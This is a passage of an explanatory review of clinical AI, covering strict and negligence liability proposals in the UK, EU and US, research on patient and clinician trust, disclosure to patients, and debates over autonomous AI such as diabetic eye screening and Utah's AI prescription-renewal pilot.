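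In its June 2026 paper, Medical Protection asks the British government to classify AI systems as products subject to strict liability. Under strict liability, a patient must prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. English law already applies this rule to many physical products through the Consumer Protection Act 1987. According to Phillips, courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Act. A patient could therefore have a strict liability claim over a faulty scanner but not over separate software that misreads its images.

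The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These powers help patients who would otherwise have to prove what went wrong inside a model that only the developer can examine.

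Strict liability would still leave some injured patients without compensation, because a product can give a wrong answer without being defective. Suppose a company accurately advertises a sepsis alert as 80% sensitive. If the alert misses 10 of 50 patients with sepsis, it has performed as advertised. A court might still decide that people were entitled to expect something safer, for example if a much better model was available at the same price. Otherwise, a patient whose sepsis was missed might have no product claim, and no negligence claim if the doctors acted reasonably. Only a scheme that required no proof of fault or defect would compensate that patient.

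The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, lawyers and industry specialists, takes a more favourable view of existing law. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the taskforce concluded that English law can largely deal with accidental harm by AI without a special liability regime. It set out its position in a legal statement prepared by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) dates the statement to 7 July 2026 and notes that the Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce's work.

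The argument for this view is that negligence is flexible enough for a court to examine what the doctor, the hospital and the developer each did, and hold more than one of them liable. Phillips gives the example of a hospital that deployed AI irresponsibly after the manufacturer had made inaccurate claims about it. She suggests that someone in the hospital's purchasing team should have a duty to assess a tool and arrange for its monitoring, even if individual doctors do not. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) adds that the final statement has more on non-delegable duties than the draft did. An organisation cannot escape these duties by giving the work to someone else, so if a hospital owes one to a patient, buying software from an outside supplier would not discharge it.

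The taskforce and Medical Protection disagree partly about what counts as an adequate law. A judge may be able to find a responsible party in most cases, as the taskforce argues, even if the doctor is still the easiest person for a patient to pursue, as Medical Protection argues. A flexible rule also takes years of cases to become predictable, and doctors have to decide whether to follow a model's advice in the meantime. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out that the taskforce's statement is not legally binding, so it cannot give them certainty. The law may also change, since Medical Protection notes that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing how product liability applies to AI.

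The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, published a framework on 29 October 2026. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. The AMA argues that physicians should not have to protect patients from harm by AI when so much of AI's development and use is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets suppliers' indemnity clauses.

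In November the AMA went further by adopting a policy that calls for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants developers to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers and others would be responsible for harmful errors caused by products they require physicians to use. This last proposal follows the principle that those who control a choice should answer for it, since a doctor who has to use a particular tool cannot choose a better one.

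The proposed protection for physicians is harder to assess because it depends on what "as intended" means. If it meant following the software's advice, physicians would have a legal reason to accept wrong advice, and would lose their protection whenever they used their own judgement instead. If it meant using the tool on suitable patients, considering the advice and recording a reason for the decision, physicians would be protected whether they followed the advice or rejected it, as long as their choice was reasonable. But courts would then have to decide what was reasonable, much as they do in negligence cases now. The protection would also leave patients worse off unless the developer or hospital could pay in the physician's place, so the insurance requirement is essential.

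Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally support making developers responsible for monitoring performance, because hospitals find it hard to identify flaws in systems whose workings they cannot see. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

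The hospitals' argument is convincing for faults inside the model, but monitoring also requires information that developers often lack. A developer may not know that a hospital has changed its scanners or that nurses on one ward have stopped responding to alerts, while the hospital may not know that the same fault has appeared at ten other hospitals. If the law made only one party responsible, the other would have less reason to share what it knew. Shared liability would give both a reason to look for faults, but patients would need a way to get compensation without first working out how much each party had contributed to the harm.

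## How do these systems affect trust?

Patients have to decide whether to take a doctor's advice, which may now come partly from a model. Most patients cannot check that advice, so they depend on trust.

Philosophers distinguish trust from reliance. Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will do its job. Trusting someone, in the usual philosophical sense, also means expecting goodwill from them, or a commitment that they ought to keep. Trustworthiness is a quality of the person trusted, so a patient can misjudge it by trusting a careless surgeon or distrusting an excellent one.

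Clinicians decide how far to rely on a decision support system, and patients decide whether to trust a clinician who uses one. Patients also depend on the hospital that chose the system and is supposed to monitor it, though many do not know this. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* (2026) reports a survey of 313 patients at a San Francisco hospital that serves many people with little money or insurance. Although 84% knew of commercial uses of AI, only 43% had heard of AI for diagnosis and 40% of AI for predicting illness or death. Only 5% of those invited replied, and most respondents were comfortable with technology, so awareness among all patients may be lower.

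People cannot trust or distrust a system they have never heard of, but they can trust or distrust the hospital that uses it. Hospitals and companies cannot gain this trust by asking for it. *Before and beyond trust* (2021) gives the example of care.data, an English plan to pool patients' medical records, and argues that asking doubtful people for trust can make them withdraw. De Proost and Pozzi (2024), in *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, likewise focus on the institutions behind the software, and ask how an institution that has earned distrust could regain trust.

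### Why more trust is not the aim

Suppose a doctor is right in 80 of every 100 cases and has two systems, each for a different group of 100 patients. One system is right in 90 cases and the other in 70. A doctor who follows both systems gets 160 of the 200 cases right, and so does a doctor who ignores both. A doctor who follows only the better system gets 170 right. In this example, persuading doctors to trust AI in general would not reduce errors, but helping them tell which system is better would prevent ten.

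In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025), an international panel of experts agreed that only well-founded trust is worth promoting. *MDEF-AI* (2026) describes the goal as "appropriate reliance", in which clinicians' confidence matches the system's actual reliability. It also distinguishes people's initial trust from the trust they keep after using a system, which matters because a system's reliability can change.

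### Whether a system can be trusted at all

In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) argues that a medical AI system can be reliable but never trustworthy. He compares two people. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave home at nine every Monday for a month, and relies on her to do it again next week. Brendan relies on Dr Smith, who has treated him for 15 years, to relieve his painful chronic illness. Both have good grounds for their expectations, but only Brendan trusts the person he relies on.

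Hatherley draws on several philosophers to explain the difference. Brendan may believe that Dr Smith considers his interests because they are his, or he may count on her goodwill. He may also think that she ought to help him, and would blame her if she did not try. Hatherley argues that AI cannot be trusted on any of these accounts, because it has no motives and nobody could sensibly blame it for a fatal misdiagnosis.

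Hatherley's conclusion about medicine depends on his view that doctors will be obliged to defer to an AI system's judgement once it outperforms them. Patients would then depend on the system for important decisions, and could lose some of the trust that makes them willing to reveal sensitive information and keep to a treatment. If AI were just another instrument, like a stethoscope, patients would go on trusting the doctor who interpreted it.

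Some critics reject his account of trust. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, objects that at least one philosophical account of trust between agents would allow a medical AI to be trustworthy. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026) describes Ferrario and colleagues' account, in which trusting an algorithm means relying on it while checking less closely whatever makes it reliable. A radiologist who no longer rereads every scan that the AI labels normal trusts it in this sense. Agyei reports an intermediate view by Alvarado, who holds that if any trust in AI is suitable, it is only the kind people place in a source purely for its ability to provide information.

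Much of this dispute is about which attitude deserves the name "trust". Hatherley's critics can accept that software has no goodwill, and he can accept that doctors may reasonably rely on a well-tested tool. The more practical disagreement is over whether patients have less reason to trust a doctor who defers to a system. That isn't always so. Brendan trusts Dr Smith to order the right test, explain the result and try again if the treatment fails, and she can do all this even if a machine reads the test better than she does. Hatherley's worry is more convincing if Dr Smith has ten minutes per patient and simply passes on what the system recommends, because Brendan would then be trusting her to do work that she no longer does.

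### A good record without an explanation

Doctors need a reason to think a system is reliable, but with many models they cannot see how the system reached a result. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that doctors can still be justified in believing such a model if it usually gives trustworthy results. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Developers can test it against known answers and real measurements, and check whether its results depend on a poor simplification in the model. Doctors can also consider how well such methods have worked before and what experts think of them.

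Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations do not solve the problem. Suppose a second program explains the first by drawing a heatmap. The doctor then needs a reason to believe the heatmap shows what the first program did. If the second program is also opaque, explaining it would require a third, and so on.

*Putting explainable AI in context* (2022) summarises a related argument by the philosopher Alex London. Doctors often only partly understand why a treatment works, so London thinks careful testing matters more than an explanation. Rudin, a critic of opaque models, replies that an interpretable model could in principle replace any opaque one. London answers that interpretable models often take far longer to train.

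Durán and Jongsma accept that a justified belief is not enough to justify an action. They imagine a reliable model that predicts a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both believe the prediction, but they have different treatment thresholds.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's argument compelling but point out an inconsistency. Durán and Jongsma write both that reliability does not require transparency and that transparency is necessary for reliability. Véliz and colleagues also suggest that doctors might be less complacent about a recommendation if they could retrace how it was reached. Later experiments found that explanations sometimes help and sometimes make wrong advice more persuasive,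 as discussed under automation bias.

A system can also stop being reliable. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that has learned that patients living near a toxic factory tend to have severe cancer, and so rightly leans towards that diagnosis when their scans are unclear. If the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, the model may start to overdiagnose severe cancer there. Surgeons may then remove tumours that would never have caused harm, and those patients will do well, which makes the model look successful. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment. Good outcomes alone would not reveal it, but a hospital that knew the factory had closed would at least have a reason to retest the model.

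A model's record of accuracy is an average. Suppose a model is right for 95% of 900 ordinary patients and for 50% of 100 patients with an unusual anatomy. Its overall accuracy is 90.5%, which is a good reason to rely on it for the ordinary patients but not for the others. An explanation might alert the doctor to this problem. A record with separate figures for each group would too, and a hospital can check such a record against its own patients.

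### The patient's own goals

An accurate system can still recommend a treatment that the patient does not want. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that sorted cancer treatments into recommended, worth considering and not recommended. It ranked them by how long patients survived without disease. Some patients would give up some survival time for a less unpleasant treatment, but nothing in the ranking showed them that it reflected a judgment about which outcomes matter most. McDougall warns of a return to paternalism, with the computer rather than the doctor assumed to know best.

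Suppose one treatment gives a patient 14 months of life, 8 of them badly ill, and a gentler one gives 10 months, 2 of them badly ill. If a badly ill month is worth w good months, the first treatment is worth 6 + 8w good months and the second 8 + 2w, so the first is better only if w is more than 1/3. Ranking the treatments by length of life puts the first on top for every patient, including those for whom w is 0.1.

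Durán and Jongsma reply that the fault lies in offering too little choice, not in the model's opacity. They would have the system list several suitable treatments with their risks and side effects. McDougall thinks this brings in patients' values too late, because they should shape the ranking from the start. The order may well matter in practice, since radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues usually adopted a wrong diagnosis when GPT-4 put it first on a list.

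McDougall proposes "value-flexible" software that would use each patient's goals to rank the options. In the example, the patient would supply the weight w. But a single weight cannot express every goal. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (2024) describes Alice, who would accept the discomfort of chemotherapy only if it let her live to see her granddaughter born. If the birth were 12 months away, Alice would choose the 14-month treatment even if w were very low. If it were 18 months away, neither treatment would be likely to keep her alive long enough. To judge whether the advice suits her, her doctor needs to see the predicted survival with each treatment, not just a ranking.

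### How people rate a doctor who uses AI

Several experiments have found that people think less of a doctor who uses AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated a fictional doctor. The control group read a description that did not mention AI, while the other groups read that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment.

| | No AI mentioned | Administration | Diagnosis | Treatment |
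|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

All three uses of AI lowered every rating significantly, but their effects did not differ significantly from one another. Even AI used for administration made the doctor seem less trustworthy, so fear of a wrong diagnosis cannot be the whole explanation. Participants may have taken any mention of AI as a sign that the doctor would pay them less attention.

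Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed that labeling medical advice as coming from an AI can by itself lower people's trust in it. Their 2,280 participants all read the same advice. Those who thought it came from an AI, or from a doctor working with one, found it less reliable and less empathetic than those who thought it came from a doctor alone, and were less willing to follow it.

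*Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026) found the same pattern among 1,030 people who read advertisements for invented family doctors. Younger participants reacted more strongly, so the penalty may not fade as they grow older and replace today's older patients. However, the comparison doctors stated that they never use AI, so part of the gap could be approval of that promise rather than disapproval of AI.

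Patients give a different account when researchers ask them directly. In focus groups reported in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (2025), participants generally said that using AI would not change their opinion of their doctor, and some saw it as a sign that the doctor was keeping up to date. They were thinking of doctors they knew, sometimes after years of care, while the experiments described strangers. People may also predict their own reactions poorly.

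Surveys show that people accept AI more readily when a doctor stays in charge. *From Assistance to Autonomy* (2026) cites a hospital survey across 43 countries that found mostly favourable views and a marked preference for explainable AI supervised by a physician. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (2026) reports an American survey of 524 adults, in which 62.8% placed the most trust in a doctor who diagnosed a complex case alone. A further 26.7% preferred the doctor to diagnose first and then consult AI for a second opinion, and 7.8% preferred AI to go first and the doctor to check. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with AI in either order than with conventional references, so the arrangement people trusted most was the least accurate of the three. That trial used written cases, and few members of the public would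 know of it.

Patients may be willing to consider AI's advice even when they have little trust in it. *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness* (2026) surveyed men whose doctors were monitoring their prostate cancer instead of treating it immediately. The men trusted physicians more than AI, but most would consider its recommendations, including most of those who trusted it least.

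Some patients base their trust in a system on whether their doctor trusts it. *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (2026) reports interviews with 20 patients and 11 health professionals about a planned heart-disease tool. Fourteen patients and ten professionals wanted evidence that the tool was valid. But eight patients said they would trust it if their doctor did, and five professionals found it important that colleagues trusted and used it. Relying on other people's trust is justified only if at least one of them has examined the evidence.

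Doctors who use AI also risk losing their colleagues' respect. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (2025), 276 clinicians rated a fictional physician's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The average was 5.93 for a physician who used no generative AI, 4.99 for one who used it to verify a decision and 3.79 for one who used it as the main tool for making the decision. Doubting a doctor who relies mainly on generative AI may be reasonable, but the lower rating for verification is harder to justify, since the same clinicians agreed on average that generative AI can improve accuracy. Doctors who expect this reaction have a reason to hide their use of AI, or to avoid it when it would help.

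### When the radiologist and the AI disagree

Patients who can read both the AI's opinion and the clinician's may find that they conflict. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 American adults to imagine having a lung cancer screening scan. The less worrying reading was a 7 mm nodule with a 1% to 2% risk of cancer, with a recommendation for another scan in six months. The more worrying one was a 9 mm nodule with a 5% to 15% risk, with a recommendation for more imaging immediately. Participants rated how much they agreed with the radiologist's recommendation on a six-point scale.

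| What participants read | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone advised waiting | 4.57 |
| Radiologist and AI both advised waiting | 4.55 |
| Radiologist advised more testing than AI | 4.63 |
| Radiologist advised less testing than AI | 4.01 |

The only radiologist participants agreed with less was the one who dismissed the AI's warning. They were also less likely to recommend that radiologist to family and friends. They agreed just as much with a radiologist who rejected the AI's advice in order to do more tests, so they were not simply siding with the AI. People who generally want more medical care disagreed more strongly with the radiologist who dismissed the warning, but people who generally want less care did not agree with that radiologist significantly more.

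The experiment had no group in which a second radiologist gave the warning, so it cannot show whether people respond to AI in particular or to any sign that a doctor may have missed cancer. Either way, the radiologist has a reason to order the extra test. Mock jurors in the earlier experiments were also harsher on a radiologist who dismissed a correct warning. A radiologist who dismisses a warning therefore risks a lawsuit if the AI was right and an unhappy patient even if it was wrong.

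### What clinicians say and what they do

Clinicians' stated trust in a system is a poor guide to how they use it. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Gaube and colleagues in which inexperienced clinicians said they were sceptical of AI but still followed its wrong advice. *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of primary care physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained errors. More than half of the physicians left at least one error uncorrected, and 35% to 45% submitted a faulty draft unchanged, so patients who receive such messages are trusting a review that missed errors.

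Clinicians at the Kenyan clinics, who used AI Consult in their daily work, often did not follow its sound advice. Interviews in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (2026) suggest that clinicians can avoid a tool for reasons other than distrust. Some saw little value in a system that only repeated their own reasoning from the same data, and one said that some doctors will not use a tool if they have to open another program. A hospital that mistakes low use for distrust may try to build confidence in the tool when it needs to fix the software.

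Zhu and colleagues studied AICare, a system that shows how a patient's risk has changed over time and which factors contributed most. Hospitals in the study had already built it into their records. Sixteen specialists in kidney disease and obstetrics worked on cases with and without it. They felt more confident with AICare and found the work less demanding, but their accuracy was about the same, though the group was too small to rule out a modest change. Clinicians who become more confident without becoming more accurate may be less likely to look for their own mistakes.

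In interviews, the clinicians said they came to trust AICare by comparing its reasons with their own. Senior clinicians explored the data more actively and used it to challenge the system, while junior ones used the system to organise their analysis. Disagreeing with AICare did not necessarily reduce their trust if it showed plausible evidence. This is reasonable when the evidence is sound, but physicians who used CORA were also more likely to accept a wrong answer when they thought a source supported it.

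### What to tell patients

*From Assistance to Autonomy* cites research finding that patients react badly if a doctor does not disclose the use of AI, but also think less of a doctor who does. The same summary reports that acceptance rises when physicians endorse the system and explain it, which could partly solve this problem. The surveys and interviews suggest that the explanation should cover more than the fact that AI is used. Of the 524 American adults, 93.9% said it was at least very important for their trust that doctors had training in AI's limitations and errors, and most of the patients asked about the heart-disease tool wanted evidence that it worked.

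Telling patients that software was used can be worthwhile even if it lowers their trust. If a woman believes that a radiologist read her mammogram, but only software did, her trust is based on a mistake. Telling her may reduce that trust, but it also lets her ask how often the software misses cancer, or request a human reading. But telling patients that software helped schedule their appointment could make them trust the doctor less without helping them decide anything.

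*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that it is not yet clear how much hospitals will tell patients, or whether informed consent requires them to. Dullabh and colleagues call for policies on transparency and patient consent, and for risk-based rules on when to use generative AI. Such a policy could make the duty to tell patients depend on how much the system shaped the decision. A doctor would not have to mention software that only tidied up the notes, but would have to tell the patient if a model's prediction was the reason for changing a treatment. A hospital that let software clear scans by itself would have to tell patients before the scan.

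The argument for this rule is that patients consent to a decision partly because of who they think made it. The more a system contributes, the more mistaken they will be about who made the decision if nobody tells them. The rule also keeps disclosures few enough for patients to notice them.

The main difficulty with a duty to tell patients about a system's influence is that clinicians may not know how much it influenced them. A doctor who saw the model's diagnosis before forming an opinion cannot easily tell what they would have thought without it. Hospitals also have an interest in describing a system's role as minor. It would be safer to base the duty on what the system could change, which a hospital can work out in advance, than on what each doctor remembers.

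Whether the AI influenced a decision cannot be the only test for telling the patient about it. In the lung-scan experiment, the radiologist who dismissed the AI's warning gave the same advice as the radiologist who worked alone. A rule based only on influence would not require disclosure in that case, because the AI had not changed the decision. But a patient deciding whether to wait six months would probably want to know that a well-tested system had estimated the risk of cancer at 5% to 15%, and why the radiologist disagreed.

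## Should the clinician always have the last word?

Patients accept AI more readily when a doctor stays in charge, and medical societies think a doctor should. The American College of Physicians would limit AI to a supportive role, and the AMA calls it "augmented intelligence" to stress that it assists. Emanuel and colleagues reject this view in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026). They argue that AI alone is likely to outperform doctors, with or without AI assistance, at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready by 2030 to do some of this work unsupervised, according to *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (*Medical Economics*, 2026).

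### The case for letting the model decide

Clinicians' overrides lower a model's accuracy if they are wrong more often than right. Emanuel and colleagues think doctors are poor at spotting a strong model's mistakes. They rely partly on an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people assisted by a stronger AI did worse than the AI alone. According to Medical Economics, they also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that doctors with AI did not outperform AI alone. They add that about 75% of studies on the subject have found that people distrust and override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and that experts do this most.

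Checking also takes time that other patients need. Suppose a clinic gets 40 requests a day to renew a prescription, and a doctor spends three minutes on each. That takes two hours a day, enough for eight 15-minute appointments. If the doctor changes one decision in 200, the clinic gives up 40 appointments for each change, and some of the changes will be mistakes. The lost time matters more where doctors are scarce. An executive at Intermountain Health, a hospital group in Utah, expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

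In one trial with real patients, cited by Emanuel and colleagues, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Some of that advantage probably came from not waiting for a clinician, rather than from better judgement about doses. That still supports the case for AI autonomy, because requiring a clinician's approval can delay treatment.

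The evidence that doctors fail to improve on AI is stronger than the evidence that they make its decisions worse. The review of 52 studies found no gain from adding a doctor, but it didn't find a loss either. The 106 experiments did find a loss, but most of them were not medical, and they mainly tested people who received advice and then decided. In the GPT-4 diagnosis trial, doctors typed questions into a chatbot rather than reviewing a finished answer. A supervisor who steps in only when a patient seems to be in danger might make far fewer mistaken overrides. The trial in Kenya, where clinicians often rejected justified red alerts, is better evidence that doctors make AI worse, although it had no group treated by the model alone.

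Emanuel and colleagues also point to chess, where by 2017 computers alone had surpassed the best teams of people and computers. But unlike a chess computer, which has the full position, a medical model has only what somebody has recorded about the patient. According to epocrates, Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there.

### Replies that could expire

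Nearly all the comparisons use prepared cases. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji adds that doing better on measurable steps, such as ordering the recommended test, does not always make patients healthier. His example is the Kenyan trial, where better notes did not clearly mean fewer treatment failures. He asks for comparisons in real care that measure outcomes, safety and patients' experience.

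This reply will no longer be convincing if models do well in such comparisons, and some of the newer evidence is closer to practice. In an April 2026 *Science* paper by Brodeur and colleagues, as summarised by epocrates, a model found the correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for physicians. The gap was widest when little information was available, as in early triage, but the model worked only from text.

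Another study compared AI recommendations with those of physicians in virtual urgent care. ACSH's *Is the Chatbot Smarter Than Your Doctor?* reports that reviewers rated the AI's recommendation optimal about three quarters of the time and the physician's about two thirds. When the physician did better, it was often because they noticed a change in the patient's story or a subtle finding on examination. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the study covered simple complaints, that the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, and that the AI made no recommendation in 21% of cases. The missing recommendations are a limitation, but they also suggest a division of labour in which the doctor sees the patients about whom the software is unsure.

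A related reply is that a system can perform well on average and still fail in rare, dangerous cases that a clinician would catch. But in the experiments with planted errors, clinicians often missed the errors, and a reviewer who sees one serious error in 500 cases has even less reason to stay alert. Whether clinicians add this protection is a factual question, and the answer may differ from task to task.

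A model also repeats its errors in every clinic that uses it. Suppose one doctor in 20 has forgotten that two drugs interact. In a region with 100 doctors of equal workload, about 5% of the patients who take both drugs are at risk. If every clinic relies on one model with the same gap in its knowledge, all of those patients are at risk. However, a developer who finds the gap can fix it everywhere at once, which is faster than informing 100 doctors. Better models will have fewer gaps, but clinics that use the same model will still share them, so this reason for letting the clinician decide will weaken but not disappear.

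Somebody also has to examine the patient. One clinician quoted by Advisory Board (2026) said, "AI saw stable data. I saw the patient." At present this is a strong argument for letting the clinician decide when a patient might be seriously ill, because a patient can look grey and frightened before the blood pressure falls. Cameras and sensors may come to detect more of these signs. Whoever examines the patient also does not have to make the decision, since a nurse could record the findings and the model could interpret them.

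### Replies that rest on values

However accurate the model becomes, the patient should judge how much discomfort to accept for a longer life. That gives the patient, rather than the clinician, the last word on treatment. A patient who wants to discuss the choice with a person has a good claim to do so, but the doctor doesn't need the power to overrule the software's reading of the scan to have that conversation.

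The clinician quoted by Advisory Board also says that accountability cannot be automated. Software cannot apologise, lose a licence or pay damages, but a company or hospital can pay damages. Somebody will always need to answer for harm, though it could be someone other than the doctor on duty.

In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department. Many people would not, and a health service should respect that even if they are wrong about the risks. But preferences change with experience, and a service can offer a human doctor to those who want one without imposing one on everybody else. A patient choosing between software tonight and an appointment in three months may also answer differently from one who can see a doctor right away.

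### Dividing the work

Some arrangements fall between having a doctor approve everything and having software decide everything, and give each a separate job. In the *JAMA* article *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod Khosla, an investor in AI companies, and his co-author take a position partly in this middle ground. They accept that doctors assisted by AI may be a perfectly good way to deliver care, but they object to the rule that doctors must always have the final say.

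The work can be divided by case, as under a deferral rule, or by stage, with the model taking the history and the doctor examining the patient and discussing treatment. *Beyond autonomy*, a journal article that favors AI "teammates" over AI doctors, cites a Stanford study in which combining the best individual AI agents lowered diagnostic accuracy from 77.4% to 67.7%. This is a reason to test any division of the work as a whole, since doctors and software could also combine badly, for example if the model's summary left out a detail the doctor needed.

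In 2025, Google's researchers tested a way of dividing the work by stage. A version of AMIE interviewed the patient by text but was not allowed to give a diagnosis or individual advice. It then sent a primary care doctor a summary with a proposed diagnosis and plan, which the doctor could edit before anything went to the patient. Across 60 scenarios with actors as patients, the final decisions were better when AMIE had done the interview than when nurse practitioners, physician assistants or other doctors had done it under the same restrictions. These clinicians do not normally work that way, so the comparison probably understates their ability.

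This arrangement still leaves the final decision to the doctor, but at a time when the doctor can concentrate. It saves time because one doctor can review consultations in a batch. However, the doctor sees only what AMIE's questions covered. If a patient didn't mention a recent fall because nobody asked, the doctor won't learn of it from the summary, however carefully they read it.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

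A third possibility is full autonomy for a narrow task. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. No clinician has to read the photographs. In the trial that supported its authorisation, the software flagged 173 of the 198 patients whom a specialist reading centre judged to have more than mild disease, and cleared 556 of the 621 judged not to have it.

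The software missed about one in eight patients with the disease, so accuracy alone does not explain why autonomy is acceptable here. The task also limits the damage from a mistake. A specialist examines everyone the software flags, so a false alarm leads to an extra visit, not an operation. A patient with a missed early case should have another test in a year, and many diabetic patients would otherwise have no eye test at all. But the software does not look for every eye disease, and a patient who hears "negative" may think it does.

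Payment has been an obstacle to such systems. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, proposed a separate payment category for software-based services, including retinal imaging AI. The law firm warns that paying for each use could encourage overuse, because each extra use costs the software's owner almost nothing.

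### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has allowed a company, Doctronic, to test software that renews prescriptions. In January 2026 the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract with safety and privacy protections (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

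Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes software that checks whether the patient is in Utah, reads their prescription history and asks clinical questions. The software then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor. The pilot began with about 190 common drugs and a $4 charge per renewal.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases for software that renews prescriptions. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each one soon afterwards, and in the third, doctors check only a random sample. In every phase, the software cannot start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, and patients must still see a doctor at regular intervals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription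 refill pilot program in Utah* gives a different account of the second phase. It says the company will check only 10% of cases, which is a much weaker safeguard.

The contract contains other protections. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to tell patients they are dealing with AI and to send monthly reports, including how often doctors agree with the AI. Either side can end the agreement at any time, and injured patients keep their right to sue. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

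In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that without one a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for years. The state refused because a doctor was still reviewing every decision. That answers the board's objection to the first phase but not to the other two, which remove the doctor from the renewal decision.

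The company's doctors produced the results for the first five months. The percentages Fierce Healthcare reports work out roughly like this for 100 requests.

| AI's decision | Doctors' opinion | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, but a second approved | 4 |
| Renew | Neither doctor approved | 2 |
| Refer to a doctor | Doctor agreed | 19 |
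| Refer to a doctor | Doctor thought it too cautious | 9 |

Doctronic can report that doctors supported 97% of its AI's renewals, but this figure counts a renewal as sound if either of two doctors approved it. The second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had hesitated, so nobody rechecked the 66 renewals that the first doctor readily approved, which may include mistakes. The sample was small, and the state has started an independent review. Before the launch, Doctronic told regulators that its system matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, but that is a different task.

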